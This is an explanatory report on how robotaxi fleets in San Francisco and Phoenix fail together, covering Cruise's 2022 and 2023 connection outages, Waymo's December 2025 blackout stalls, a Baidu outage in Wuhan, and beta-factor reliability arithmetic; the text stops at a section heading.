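# Correlated failures of robotaxi fleets in San Francisco and Phoenix

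## How a robotaxi fleet is run and how its cars can fail together

A robotaxi is a taxi in which an automated driving system (ADS), made up of software and hardware, does all the driving. Passengers order the car through a phone app. Companies run robotaxis in fleets of hundreds or thousands, and the cars in a fleet are far more alike than any group of human drivers. They run the same software, use the same maps, connect to the same company servers, and depend on the same remote staff when the software cannot resolve a situation by itself.

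Because the cars are alike in this way, one fault can make many of them misbehave at once. Between 2022 and 2026, robotaxis in San Francisco or Phoenix stopped in groups after losing contact with their servers, waited for help during a blackout, honked at one another in a parking lot, and drove into closed freeway lanes. All of these episodes were accidents, but they bear on how far one software system can determine what every machine in a fleet does, in taxi fleets and others.

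### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, whose robotaxi service no longer exists, was about 90% owned by General Motors (GM). *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) lists San Francisco, Austin and Houston among the cities Cruise served at its height. Cruise also ran cars in Phoenix. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work, citing the time and money needed for growth and an increasingly competitive market (GM, 2024). It planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own to work on automation for privately owned cars. A collision with a pedestrian in San Francisco contributed to the decision. Cruise lost the use of its California permits after the collision (KQED, *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*).

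Waymo belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google, and began as Google's self-driving car project. Its public robotaxi service started in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, according to *Rise of the machines*, a crash study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo's cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, they drove 70,000 driverless miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024.

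Counts of the fleet go out of date within months. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026), a company blog post from February, gave a total of 3,000 cars. In October, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported about 4,000, with a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. The latest number comes from a recall in November 2026, which covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* relays a lower count, 3,871, for the same recalls. The higher figure fits better with the October number and the pace of growth, but nobody outside the company keeps a running count.

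The figures for individual cities are even less precise. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown from September 2026 that put more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, just under a third of the fleet, and more than 500 in Phoenix. The two service areas are similar in size, at more than 330 square miles and 350 square miles respectively. The San Francisco area therefore has roughly three and a half Waymo cars per square mile, and Phoenix has about one and a half. If the same share of each fleet stopped, the San Francisco area would have more than twice as many stopped cars per square mile as Phoenix.

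### One trip, and what each car shares with the others

A trip starts at a depot, where staff charge, clean and repair the car. The car's computer holds the current software release, the version of the ADS the company has approved for the road. (Waymo calls its ADS the "Waymo Driver".) The computer also holds a detailed map of lanes, signs and traffic lights. The company can replace the software or the map wirelessly, with an over-the-air update.

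When a passenger orders a ride, the company's servers pick a car and send it the pick-up point over the mobile phone network. The car's own computer then drives, steering and braking without waiting for the servers. The connection stays open so that the car can send its position and condition to the company and receive changes of route or destination.

If a delivery truck blocks the lane and the software cannot decide whether to wait or go round it, the car sends a request to remote assistance staff. According to Waymo, these staff neither drive the car nor watch it continuously. They answer specific requests with advice, which the ADS can use or reject. The median one-way message delay is about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and about 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. A car at 25 miles per hour travels a little under two metres in 150 milliseconds. That delay is tolerable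 for a question about a blocked lane but would be awkward for steering round a cyclist.

After the drop-off, the servers assign the car its next passenger or send it elsewhere without one. Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, even in a record month of 1,528,823 driverless rides (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Many cars that get stuck will therefore have nobody aboard to call for help or explain the situation to a police officer.

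Six things in this trip are common to many cars, and a fault in each has a different reach.

| Shared part | What it does in the trip | Which cars a fault can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Software release | Does the driving | Every car with that release, in every city |
| Map | Gives lanes, signs and traffic lights in advance | Cars that use the faulty part of the map |
| Company servers | Assign trips, exchange data with the car | Every car that connects to them |
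| Mobile network | Carries all messages to and from the car | Cars in the area of the outage |
| Remote assistance | Answers a car's requests | Every car with a request waiting |
| Depot | Charges, cleans and stores cars | Cars parked there or due back |

Only the software release is inherently shared across the whole company, so a programming error in San Francisco's cars is normally in Phoenix's too. A phone outage in San Francisco doesn't disconnect cars in Phoenix. However, a local event can keep remote assistance staff busy when they also serve cars in distant cities.

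### The minimal risk condition

Sometimes the car cannot finish its trip. A sensor breaks, the answer from remote assistance does not come, or the road ahead lies outside the operating limits, which are the roads, weather and hours in which the company lets its cars drive. (Such limits are part of what makes these cars "Level 4" on the industry's scale of automation. As Teoh and colleagues explain, a Level 4 system needs no human driver, but only within a specified set of conditions.)

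The ADS should then bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International's standard J3016 defines as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A parking bay or road shoulder would be the natural place to stop, but the definition requires neither. A car stopped in a traffic lane with its hazard lights on can therefore qualify, though companies and cities disagree about whether it should.

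This definition concerns one car and the crash risk around it, not how many other cars have stopped nearby. A car that reaches a minimal risk condition has done what its designers intended. In what follows, a robotaxi "failure" therefore includes stalls, in which the car stops and cannot go on without help, as well as driving errors, even when the design called for the stall.

### Who regulates what

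Three agencies regulate robotaxis in San Francisco. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that determine whether and where driverless cars may use public roads, and it can also restrict those permits. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's summary of the DMV's account, three cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

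The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. A company needs its permission to carry the public and must report data on the rides. The September record above comes from that data. The CPUC calls the kind of stall described here a stoppage event, which it defines as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside assistance.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, oversees vehicle defects. Its authority is national, so it is the only one of these three agencies with any say in Phoenix. A company that finds a safety defect files a recall with NHTSA. For a robotaxi this is usually a software recall, which is remedied with new software or new operating limits and seldom requires a trip to a workshop. Waymo announced two on 20 November 2026, one for closed freeway lanes and one for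 places where a person directs traffic by hand, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The DMV had banned the cars from California's freeways only days earlier, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026). The recalls reached beyond California, to the software in every Waymo car in the country. NHTSA can also check whether a remedy worked. It did so that same month for an earlier Waymo recall over stopped school buses, opening a query that covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

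NHTSA also collects crash reports. Since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report crashes in which automation was in use. Teoh and colleagues note that a June 2025 amendment raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for police reports about human drivers. But crash reports are poorly suited to tracking correlated failures. If forty cars stop in traffic without hitting anything, they cause no injury or property damage, and the event may not appear in the federal crash data. Anyone counting such events has to rely on the CPUC's records of stoppages, the company's own statements, or accounts from people stuck behind the cars.

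### Failing together, and only seeming to

Failures are correlated when several cars fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Two cars fail independently if the chance that both fail equals the product of their individual chances of failing. If the chance that both fail is higher than that, the failures are positively dependent, and learning that one car has stalled raises the odds that the other has too.

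Several cars can fail at the same time by coincidence, even when their failures are independent. Suppose a fleet has 60 cars, each with an independent 1% chance of stalling in a given hour. Two or more will stall in about one hour out of eight. Two stuck robotaxis on the same evening are therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. Ten would be stronger evidence, as the arithmetic below shows.

Separate faults can also look like a correlated failure if someone adds them up over several days. The same invented fleet should have about 60 stalls in 100 hours. Nearly all of them would come one or two at a time, and a tow truck and a few helpers could cope with them, whereas 60 stalls in the same ten minutes would block a district.

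In an intermediate case, cars fail on different days for the same reason. The three Waymo cars near Burlingame, for example, entered construction zones on separate occasions. They never blocked anything as a group, but it would be strange to treat their errors as unrelated. *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand's lecture slides on reliability engineering, describes a similar case in industry, where humid air in a production room damages all the gas detectors in it, but the detectors may fail a long time apart. Rausand's definition of a common cause failure requires the items to fail "within a specified time", and the length of that time depends on what the system has to do. It is minutes for blocked streets, but may be months for finding out whether every car has the same defect. The Burlingame errors are separate events over the shorter period and one failure over the longer one, so it helps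 to state which period is in use before calling failures correlated.

### Five common causes

A common cause is one fault, overload or outside event that makes several cars fail. Rausand divides it into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the same thing affected several items. He writes that to look for coupling factors "is the same as to look for similarities". Typical ones are the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures, environment and location, and the cars in a robotaxi fleet share almost all of them. Five common causes account for the episodes in San Francisco and Phoenix.

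The simplest way for the cars to fail together is to lose their connection. If the servers or the mobile network go down, every car that needs the link loses it at once. The company has decided long before how the cars will respond. If it designed the software to stop a car that loses its connection, all the affected cars stop wherever they are.

A robotaxi fleet can run short of remote helpers even when no component has broken. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A ratio like that works because cars normally need help at different times. When something makes hundreds of them request help within the same few minutes, every car that needs help waits longer, including those with trivial problems.

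Cars can also fail by reacting to one another. One car stops or reverses, the next car's software responds to it, a third responds to the second, and a small disturbance passes around the group. Lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguish such cascading failures, in which one component's failure starts a chain reaction, from common cause failures, and some stricter definitions of common cause failure exclude cascades. The distinction is less sharp for a robotaxi fleet than for a power plant. The cars react alike only because they run the same rules, so their shared software is the coupling factor even when another car triggers the failure.

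Mechanical parts wear out at different rates in different cars, but a programming error is present in every car from the day the software is installed. The error stays harmless until a car meets the situation that exposes it, so a few failures can lead to a recall of the whole fleet. In 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The other cars had the same defect but had not yet encountered that situation.

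Finally, cars can fail together because of a shared outside event, such as a power cut, a flood, an earthquake or a street festival. The cars may all be working properly, but the event changes the surroundings for many of them at once, and if the software handles the new conditions badly, it does so in every affected car. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep running into unexpected situations for which they have no script. Such a situation causes correlated faults when it affects a whole district rather than a single street.

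In practice the causes combine. For example, a power cut (an outside event) can turn off the traffic lights, which leads the cars to send more requests for help than the helpers can handle, and the waiting cars then block others. Asking which of these steps would have been easiest to prevent is often more useful than asking which one was "the" cause.

They also differ in how easily engineers can anticipate them. Another set of lecture notes with the same title as Rausand's, *Common Cause Failures* (2005), grades shared causes of failure in data centres on how easy they are to anticipate and mitigate. It rates failures of a supporting system, such as loss of electrical power, as easy to anticipate and easy to mitigate if designers plan for them. Design flaws that affect a whole population of components rate lowest on both counts and usually give no warning. External events such as severe weather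 fall in between for anticipation and rate low for mitigation. Applied to robotaxis, these grades would make a lost connection the most preventable of the five and a defect in every copy the least. That seems about right to me as a ranking of foresight, but once engineers understand a software defect, they can remove it from all the cars with an over-the-air update, which they couldn't do with a flawed steel part.

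### Sixty invented cars: what sharing does to the odds

How much difference does a shared cause make? Reliability engineers have a standard tool for this, the beta-factor model. It divides an item's failure rate into an independent part and a part that comes from shared causes:

λ = λ(independent) + λ(common), and β = λ(common) / λ

The beta factor β is thus the fraction of all failures that are common cause failures. Equivalently, if one car has just stalled, β is the probability that the stall is part of a common cause failure. In the model's basic form, a shared cause makes every car in the group fail, so β is also the probability that all the other cars have stalled too.

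The invented fleet has N = 60 cars, each with a probability p = 0.01 of stalling in a given period. The expected number of stalls is Np = 0.6 per period.

Suppose each car has a 0.01 chance of stalling in a given period. If the cars stall independently, the chance that all 60 stall at once is 0.01⁶⁰, or 10⁻¹²⁰, which is effectively zero.

If a tenth of each car's risk instead comes from one cause that stalls every car (β = 0.1), that cause occurs with probability 0.001 per period, and each car keeps a separate risk of about 0.009. Each car's total risk is still 1%, and the expected number of stalls is still 0.6. But all 60 cars now stall together about once in 1,000 periods, or once every six weeks if a period is an hour.

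| Invented fleet of 60 cars | All stalls independent | A tenth of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected stalls per period | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Periods with no stall | 55% | 58% |
| Standard deviation of the number of stalls | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| Ten or more cars stall | about 1 period in 2 billion | about 1 period in 1,000 |
| All 60 cars stall | 10⁻¹²⁰ | about 1 period in 1,000 |

The fleet with the shared cause has slightly more quiet periods, as the table shows, because some of its risk has moved from ordinary hours into rare bad ones. Someone who watched both fleets for a week would probably prefer this one, even though it is heading for a total stop.

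*Common Cause Failures*, the data-centre course, gives the same calculation for ten units that each fail with probability 1%. Without a shared cause, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻²⁰. A beta factor of 0.01 raises it to about 10⁻⁴. The course teaches engineers that adding spare units does little once a shared cause dominates, because the spares fail with the rest.

The general formula for the spread is short. Let r be the correlation between the stalls of any two cars, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always stall together. The variance of the number of stalled cars is then

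Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each car contributes p(1 − p) to the variance by itself, and these contributions add up to the part in front of the bracket. Each car also forms a pair with each of the N − 1 others, and every pair adds a term proportional to r. The average is Np, the sum of the individual chances, so correlation changes the extremes but not the average. In the invented fleet, r is about 0.099. The formula multiplies it by 59, so the bracket equals about 6.8 and the variance rises from 0.59 to 4.07.

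Because N sits inside the bracket, growth does not help in the way one might expect. Independent faults average out in a large fleet. With 20,000 cars, the size that Waymo plans for, and the same invented 1%, the number of stalls would be 200 per period with a standard deviation of about 14. With r at 0.099 the standard deviation would be around 630. (This assumes one cause that can reach all 20,000 cars, which is plausible for a software defect and much less so for a power cut.)

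Real safety statistics are mostly averages, so they are of limited use here. Teoh and colleagues found that, in data through the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. This is good evidence about the typical mile but has no bearing on r. A fleet could crash far less often than human drivers and still be the only group of vehicles in the city that can all stop in the same minute.

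The tenth in the example is invented and is not an estimate for any company. Rausand describes a checklist of about 40 questions in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which yields beta factors of 0.5% to 5% for control logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that act on their signals. A system gets a lower beta factor if its components are physically separated and differ in design. The cars in a robotaxi fleet are physically separated but differ little in design, so I don't expect those ranges to apply to them. Common cause failures are also so rare that beta factors are hard to estimate from experience in any field.

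Rausand points out two weaknesses in the model. The first is that it holds the total failure rate fixed, so a lower β means more independent failures. If a company removed the shared cause from the invented fleet, independent failures would not actually rise, and each car's risk would fall from 1% to about 0.9%. The second weakness, which is more serious for robotaxis, is that the model allows only one item to fail or all of them. Actual shared causes often affect only part of the group. A blackout covers some neighbourhoods, and a defective release stops only the cars that meet its trigger. Suppose instead that the shared cause strikes twice as often, once in 500 periods, but stops each car with a probability of one half. Each car's total risk stays at 1%, and r falls to about 0.05. When the shared cause strikes, about 30 of the 60 cars stop at the same time, which may be little better for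 a city street than all 60 stopping.

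## Loss of the shared connection: Cruise in 2022 and 2023

Cruise had two large connection outages in the early summer of 2022. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from internal documents that Wired reporters saw for *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), and from people who got stuck behind the cars.

### The outages of May and June 2022

On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes while its cars were stopped in the street. Staff could not see where the cars were or speak to the riders inside. They also could not access the system that lets Cruise's remote operators, unlike Waymo's, steer a stopped car to the side of the road. News outlets did not report the outage until July. SFist (2022) links it to a passer-by's tweet about three Cruise cars that blocked two lanes of Masonic Avenue. However, the tweet is dated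 22 May and describes a Saturday night, and 18 May was a Wednesday, so the tweet describes a different stoppage, whose cause is unknown.

The second outage came on Tuesday 28 June, four days after Cruise began to charge passengers. Over 90 minutes, nearly 60 cars across the city lost contact with a Cruise server and stopped working. The largest group formed at the corner of Gough and Fulton streets. Sean Sinha, the bouncer at a bar on Gough, said in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) that Cruise cars started driving down Gough around 10 p.m., turning right onto Fulton and stopping. At one point they blocked two of Gough's three southbound lanes. The first Cruise employee arrived after about 20 minutes, and staff finished clearing the cars after midnight.

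Published counts for that corner run from about six cars to more than twenty. Automotive Fleet's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Street in San Francisco* gives "more than six" and credits the news site TechCrunch. SFist reports at least eight, *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* at least a dozen, and Wired as many as 20. The Examiner gives both "as many as 20" and "over twenty". The high figures may all come from one source, because both of the Examiner's trace back to Sinha and Wired credits the Examiner with the story. The low figures could easily be undercounts. The Drive's *A Swarm of Self-Driving Cruise Taxis Blocked San Francisco Traffic for Hours* (2022) relays a Reddit post saying the cars stood in a line around the corner, so a single photograph would have missed some of them. A dozen or more seems likely, but Cruise gave no figure.

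That leaves some 40 cars elsewhere, of which witnesses described only a few. Around midnight a driver, Calvin Hu, pulled up near Golden Gate Park behind two Cruise cars that did not move when the light turned green. A third stood in the next lane, and several more Cruise cars had stopped behind Hu, another driver and a paratransit bus. Hu got out by driving over the kerbs of the median, and estimates that the blockade lasted at least 15 minutes. The Examiner mentions a tweet about four Cruise cars idling near Fell and Masonic at about 12:30 a.m., which may well be the same jam. The San Francisco police told the paper that they had received no reports of either incident.

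Cruise had permission to charge for rides in only 30 cars, according to SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), a filing by the city's transport agency. The outage disabled nearly twice that many, so it must also have reached cars outside the paid service, such as those on test drives or free trips. The limit restricted how many cars could carry paying passengers, but not how many depended on one server.

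### What a car does when the link fails

A robotaxi can drive without its connection, but its designers decide whether to let it. Cruise described its design only in outline, so the sequence below is the usual one for such systems.

The car and the company's servers constantly exchange short messages, partly to confirm that the link works. When the messages stop, the software first waits, because a mobile connection often drops briefly in a tunnel or between two masts. If no message arrives within a set time, the software treats the link as lost. The designers may have programmed it to then finish the trip, pull over at the next safe place, or stop in the lane. Once the car reaches its minimal risk condition, it normally stays there until the link comes back or somebody arrives in person.

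Cruise told Wired that its cars pull over and turn on their hazard lights when they have a technical problem or meet road conditions they can't handle. But pulling over requires a free space at the kerb and software that can use it. In a letter to the CPUC before the paid service began, city officials wrote that they did not believe Cruise's cars could pull over to the kerb for passengers, and that the cars double-parked in the travel lane instead. Cruise denied this. If the officials were right, a car that tried to pull over after losing its connection might still have blocked a lane.

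A fleet can also come to a standstill without a rule that stops cars when they lose the link. If every car carries on, one will eventually meet a double-parked truck and need advice it cannot get, another will finish its trip and have no next destination, and a third will get stuck behind them. These stops would build up over an hour or more, whereas a rule for lost links would stop all the affected cars within seconds of one another. The June outage looks more like a gradual buildup. Wired's figure of nearly 60 cars covers a period of 90 minutes, Sinha saw the cars drive down Gough and make a turn before they stopped, and Cruise's only explanation at the time was an issue that had caused some cars to "cluster together". Both processes may have contributed, and the published evidence isn't enough to separate them.

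A broken antenna or modem disconnects only one car, but a server fault can affect the whole fleet because every car connects to the same central systems, which handle routing, navigation and remote assistance (Tech Brew, *The day the robotaxis froze*, 2026). A second phone network for each car would help if a carrier failed, but not if the servers did. Spare servers would help unless they ran the same faulty software.

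### Why the street stayed blocked

On 18 May, the fault that disconnected the cars also prevented staff from moving them remotely. The remote steering system, the displays that show staff where each car is, and the voice line to passengers all use the connection that the cars had lost. Engineers usually treat remote recovery as a backup for when a car gets stuck, but it can't work when the cause is a server outage.

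When the connection fails, the operator has to send people. According to the Reddit post that The Drive relays, six or seven Cruise employees came to Gough and Fulton, and the first to arrive put out warning triangles. Accounts differ on whether they had remote help. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* reports that employees could not steer the cars remotely and drove them back to the depot by hand, while S&P Global's *GM-backed autonomous Cruise robo-taxis report glitch, block traffic for hours* (2022) describes both remote assistance and manual retrieval. Both accounts could be true if the connection came back partway through the night.

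If six or seven people needed about 100 minutes to clear the 20 cars at that corner, each car took about half an hour of one person's time, including waiting. At that rate, 60 cars would take roughly 30 hours of work, and the 1,200 or so Waymo cars now in the San Francisco area would take 600 hours, or six hours for a crew of 100. These estimates assume the worst case, in which every car needs a person to move it. On 18 May the connection returned after 20 minutes, and staff could use their remote tools again. The company can clear most of the cars remotely after a short outage, but during a long one it needs many drivers, who may not know where the cars are.

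### The employee's letter, Cruise's reply and the permit rule

In May 2022, the CPUC received an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to work for Cruise. The writer alleged that the company lost contact with its driverless cars "with regularity", that the cars then blocked traffic and could hinder emergency vehicles, and that sometimes only a tow truck could recover them. GM Authority's *Whistleblower Claims GM's Cruise Robotaxi Service Wasn't Ready For Launch* (2022) quotes a passage about cars stranded "individually or in clusters". The letter also claimed that employees "generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public", as quoted in Smart Cities Dive.

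The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, could not verify that the writer worked at Cruise. But the letter's central claim is fairly well supported, because Wired separately obtained internal records of the 18 May outage, and the June outage came after the letter. The "regularity" of the outages is harder to establish. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive* counts at least four losses of contact since May, but it draws on Wired, which documents only two. Wired's other cases, such as three cars stuck in the Tenderloin district on 21 June, are stoppages that nobody has linked to a server.

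The CPUC had the letter nearly two weeks before it granted Cruise's permit for paid rides, according to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*. The commission voted on 2 June, so the letter must have arrived within a few days of the 18 May outage. The CPUC did not tell Wired whether it had taken the letter into account. It began looking into the allegations after the paid service had started.

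Cruise's spokesperson, Tiffany Testo, said that the cars stuck on 18 May "were able to move over" thanks to the company's fallback systems, which at least partly contradicts the internal account of cars stopped in the street. Staff could not see the cars during the outage, so Cruise's version is presumably based on data that the cars stored and sent afterwards. Such data could well be right, but Cruise did not publish any. Testo did not answer questions about the other occasions on which cars had stopped in traffic, and the company called such stops "one aspect of our overall safety operations" in a written statement.

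The outage also raised a legal question, because for 20 minutes on 18 May Cruise's staff could not communicate with anyone in any of its cars. According to Traffic Technology Today's *California DMV approves new rules for testing AVs without human drivers*, a company that wants to test cars without a driver must certify to the DMV that each car has a communication link to a remote operator. Wired reports that the link must allow two-way communication between the employee overseeing the vehicle and the vehicle itself, including its passengers. The California Code of Regulations also includes the ability to communicate with people in the car in its definition of a remote operator.

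Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Wired that such a loss might violate Cruise's permits. Every radio link fails sometimes, so a rule that a car must have a link is hard to interpret. It could mean that the car must carry the equipment or that the equipment must work. If it must work, someone has to decide how long a gap is tolerable and how many cars it may affect at once. Neither the DMV nor the CPUC would say how the outages might affect Cruise's permits. The DMV said only that it would meet the company to gather more information about the 28 June outage.

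### North Beach, August 2023

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless service in San Francisco around the clock. The next night, just after 11 p.m., Cruise cars blocked Vallejo Street and Grant Avenue in North Beach for about 15 minutes, according to Jalopnik's *Ten Cruise Robotaxis Block Traffic Just Days After Expanding Operations*. Most reports said up to ten cars were involved. A reporter who covered a festival in Golden Gate Park that night later recalled five or six in a KQED interview.

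Cruise at first blamed the phone network. The San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023) quotes the company on "wireless connectivity issues", which it attributed to the Outside Lands festival crowd, and the police confirmed that the crowd had affected mobile service. A Cruise manager gave the same explanation in a message to Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors. The manager wrote that the festival had affected mobile data and the "ability for RA [remote assistance] advisors to route cars", as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach*.

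Five days later, Cruise changed its account. According to KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), the company now said that the jam began when a pedestrian deliberately interfered with one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. More pedestrians then came into contact with it. Other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it, and limited bandwidth on the overloaded network prolonged the jam by slowing the advisers' guidance to several of them.

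The second account is more plausible, although it rests on the company's word. Golden Gate Park is about four miles from North Beach, and a crowd of phone users mainly slows the masts near it. The manager's message had already mentioned the advisers, so the slow remote help appears in both versions. The North Beach incident was closer to a single blocked car, with a queue behind it and a poor mobile connection, than to a repeat of June 2022. Many accounts of the night still make it look like a repeat because they give only the first version.

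A slow connection can be worse than no connection. Cruise told KTVU that when the network fails, its cars try to pull off the road and can still drive without remote advisers. But a slow connection may never trigger that fallback. The software is still connected, so it keeps the car in the lane while it waits for a reply to its request. None of Cruise's statements specify how long its cars would wait, and the photographs from Grant Avenue show the cars in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on.

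Network problems probably did more harm near the park itself. Cruise said that the data lag and the crowds there forced its field staff to move several cars by hand. According to Fortune (2023), a police officer drove one stalled Cruise car out of the way but could not get control of the others, and the street had to close. Cruise said that it had addressed the problems and reported no recurrence on Saturday or Sunday, while the festival continued. Peskin was unimpressed by Cruise's correction. He replied that, whatever had disabled the cars, the company had admitted that its remote assistants couldn't reach them in time to move them. He had earlier asked what would happen if phone service went down in an emergency, and Cruise did not answer that question in its new explanation.

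### NHTSA's inquiry into immobilised cars

By the time of the North Beach jam, NHTSA had been investigating Cruise for eight months. On 12 December 2022, it opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into cars that braked too hard and cars that became immobilised. In the opening document, NHTSA (2022) listed three crashes and two injuries, all from reports of hard braking. It had no figures for immobilisation. The agency had heard of several incidents from Cruise, the press and San Francisco's transport agencies but did not know the total, and it set out to establish how often the cars stopped, for how long, and how this affected safety.

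NHTSA's investigation lasted 20 months and drew on data from Cruise and five other operators. When it closed the case on 20 August 2024, NHTSA (2024) reported 7,632 hard-braking events and ten crashes to which Cruise's cars had contributed, four of which involved injuries. Cruise had updated the software and, eleven days earlier, had filed a recall of its whole US fleet over unexpected braking. The recall did not address immobilisation. NHTSA found that the risk from an immobilised car depended heavily on where it stood and whether other drivers could see it, which the automatic hazard lights made easier. None of the immobilisations it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury.

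That finding is reassuring about a single stopped car on a city street. However, the closing summary still does not give the number of immobilisations or how many cars stopped together. NHTSA was asking whether another vehicle might hit a stationary robotaxi. By that measure, the twenty or so cars that stopped at Gough and Fulton had their lights on and caused no harm, and the assessment would have been the same if they had stopped on twenty different nights. NHTSA did not mention the shared server in its published reasoning.

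### A similar outage in Wuhan

Waymo's group stoppages in San Francisco have had other causes. A power cut caused the December 2025 stoppage. In July 2026, holiday gridlock left cars idling until their batteries ran flat, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026).

The closest parallel to Cruise's outages happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when cars of Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, halted on the city's ring roads and other main routes. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the local fleet at over 1,000. Police gave the cause only as a "system failure". A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*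 (2026), traces the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which made the software stop them where they were. If that is right, the mechanism was the same as when Cruise lost a server. The recovery tools also failed in a similar way. Some passengers could not get help through the emergency button or the in-car phone, and one waited nearly two hours on an elevated road. There is less official evidence than for Cruise, because Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The outage was more dangerous than Cruise's because some cars stopped in fast lanes, and vehicles behind ran into several of them, although police reported no injuries. The regulatory response was also much stronger. China suspended new permits for driverless cars, as Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous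 Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports, and resumed them only in July. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, now requires an automated driving system to cope by itself when communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails.

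## Too few human helpers at once: Waymo in the December 2025 blackout

During the San Francisco blackout of Saturday 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests to its staff that the staff fell behind. Many cars waited in the street at traffic lights without power. Most of the cars could probably still reach the staff, unlike in Cruise's outages, when staff could not reach the cars. The blackout began with a fire at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local power company. It affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, according to Fortune.

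### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

Waymo (2026) gave the fullest timeline in a filing to the CPUC on 30 January. Three weeks earlier, the company had cited trade secrets in declining to give the commission a timeline or the number of stalled cars, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon. At about 3 p.m. it began calling cars back to their depots, but only because its own facilities had lost power. From about 5 p.m., cars requested remote assistance far more often than usual and waited longer for answers. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or bring them in. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

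The noon start is odd because the fire department didn't send its first crew to the substation until 2:18 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Some traffic lights may have failed earlier for another reason, but neither document explains the gap.

Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. City records contain a few early cases. The first fire crew at the substation found a Waymo car in the way at about 2:20 p.m. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) puts the first complaint to the city's 311 line at about 2:30 p.m., when a Waymo stood still at a dark signal at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard. These cases fit Waymo's account, since two stuck cars in a fleet of several hundred are weak evidence of a shared cause. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who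 runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March that problems with the cars started "almost immediately", as The Voice of San Francisco reported.

The stoppages continued after Waymo suspended the service. The suspension stopped new rides at once, but clearing the streets took much longer because cars with passengers still had to finish their trips and empty cars had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot or parking space. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

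### What the counts include

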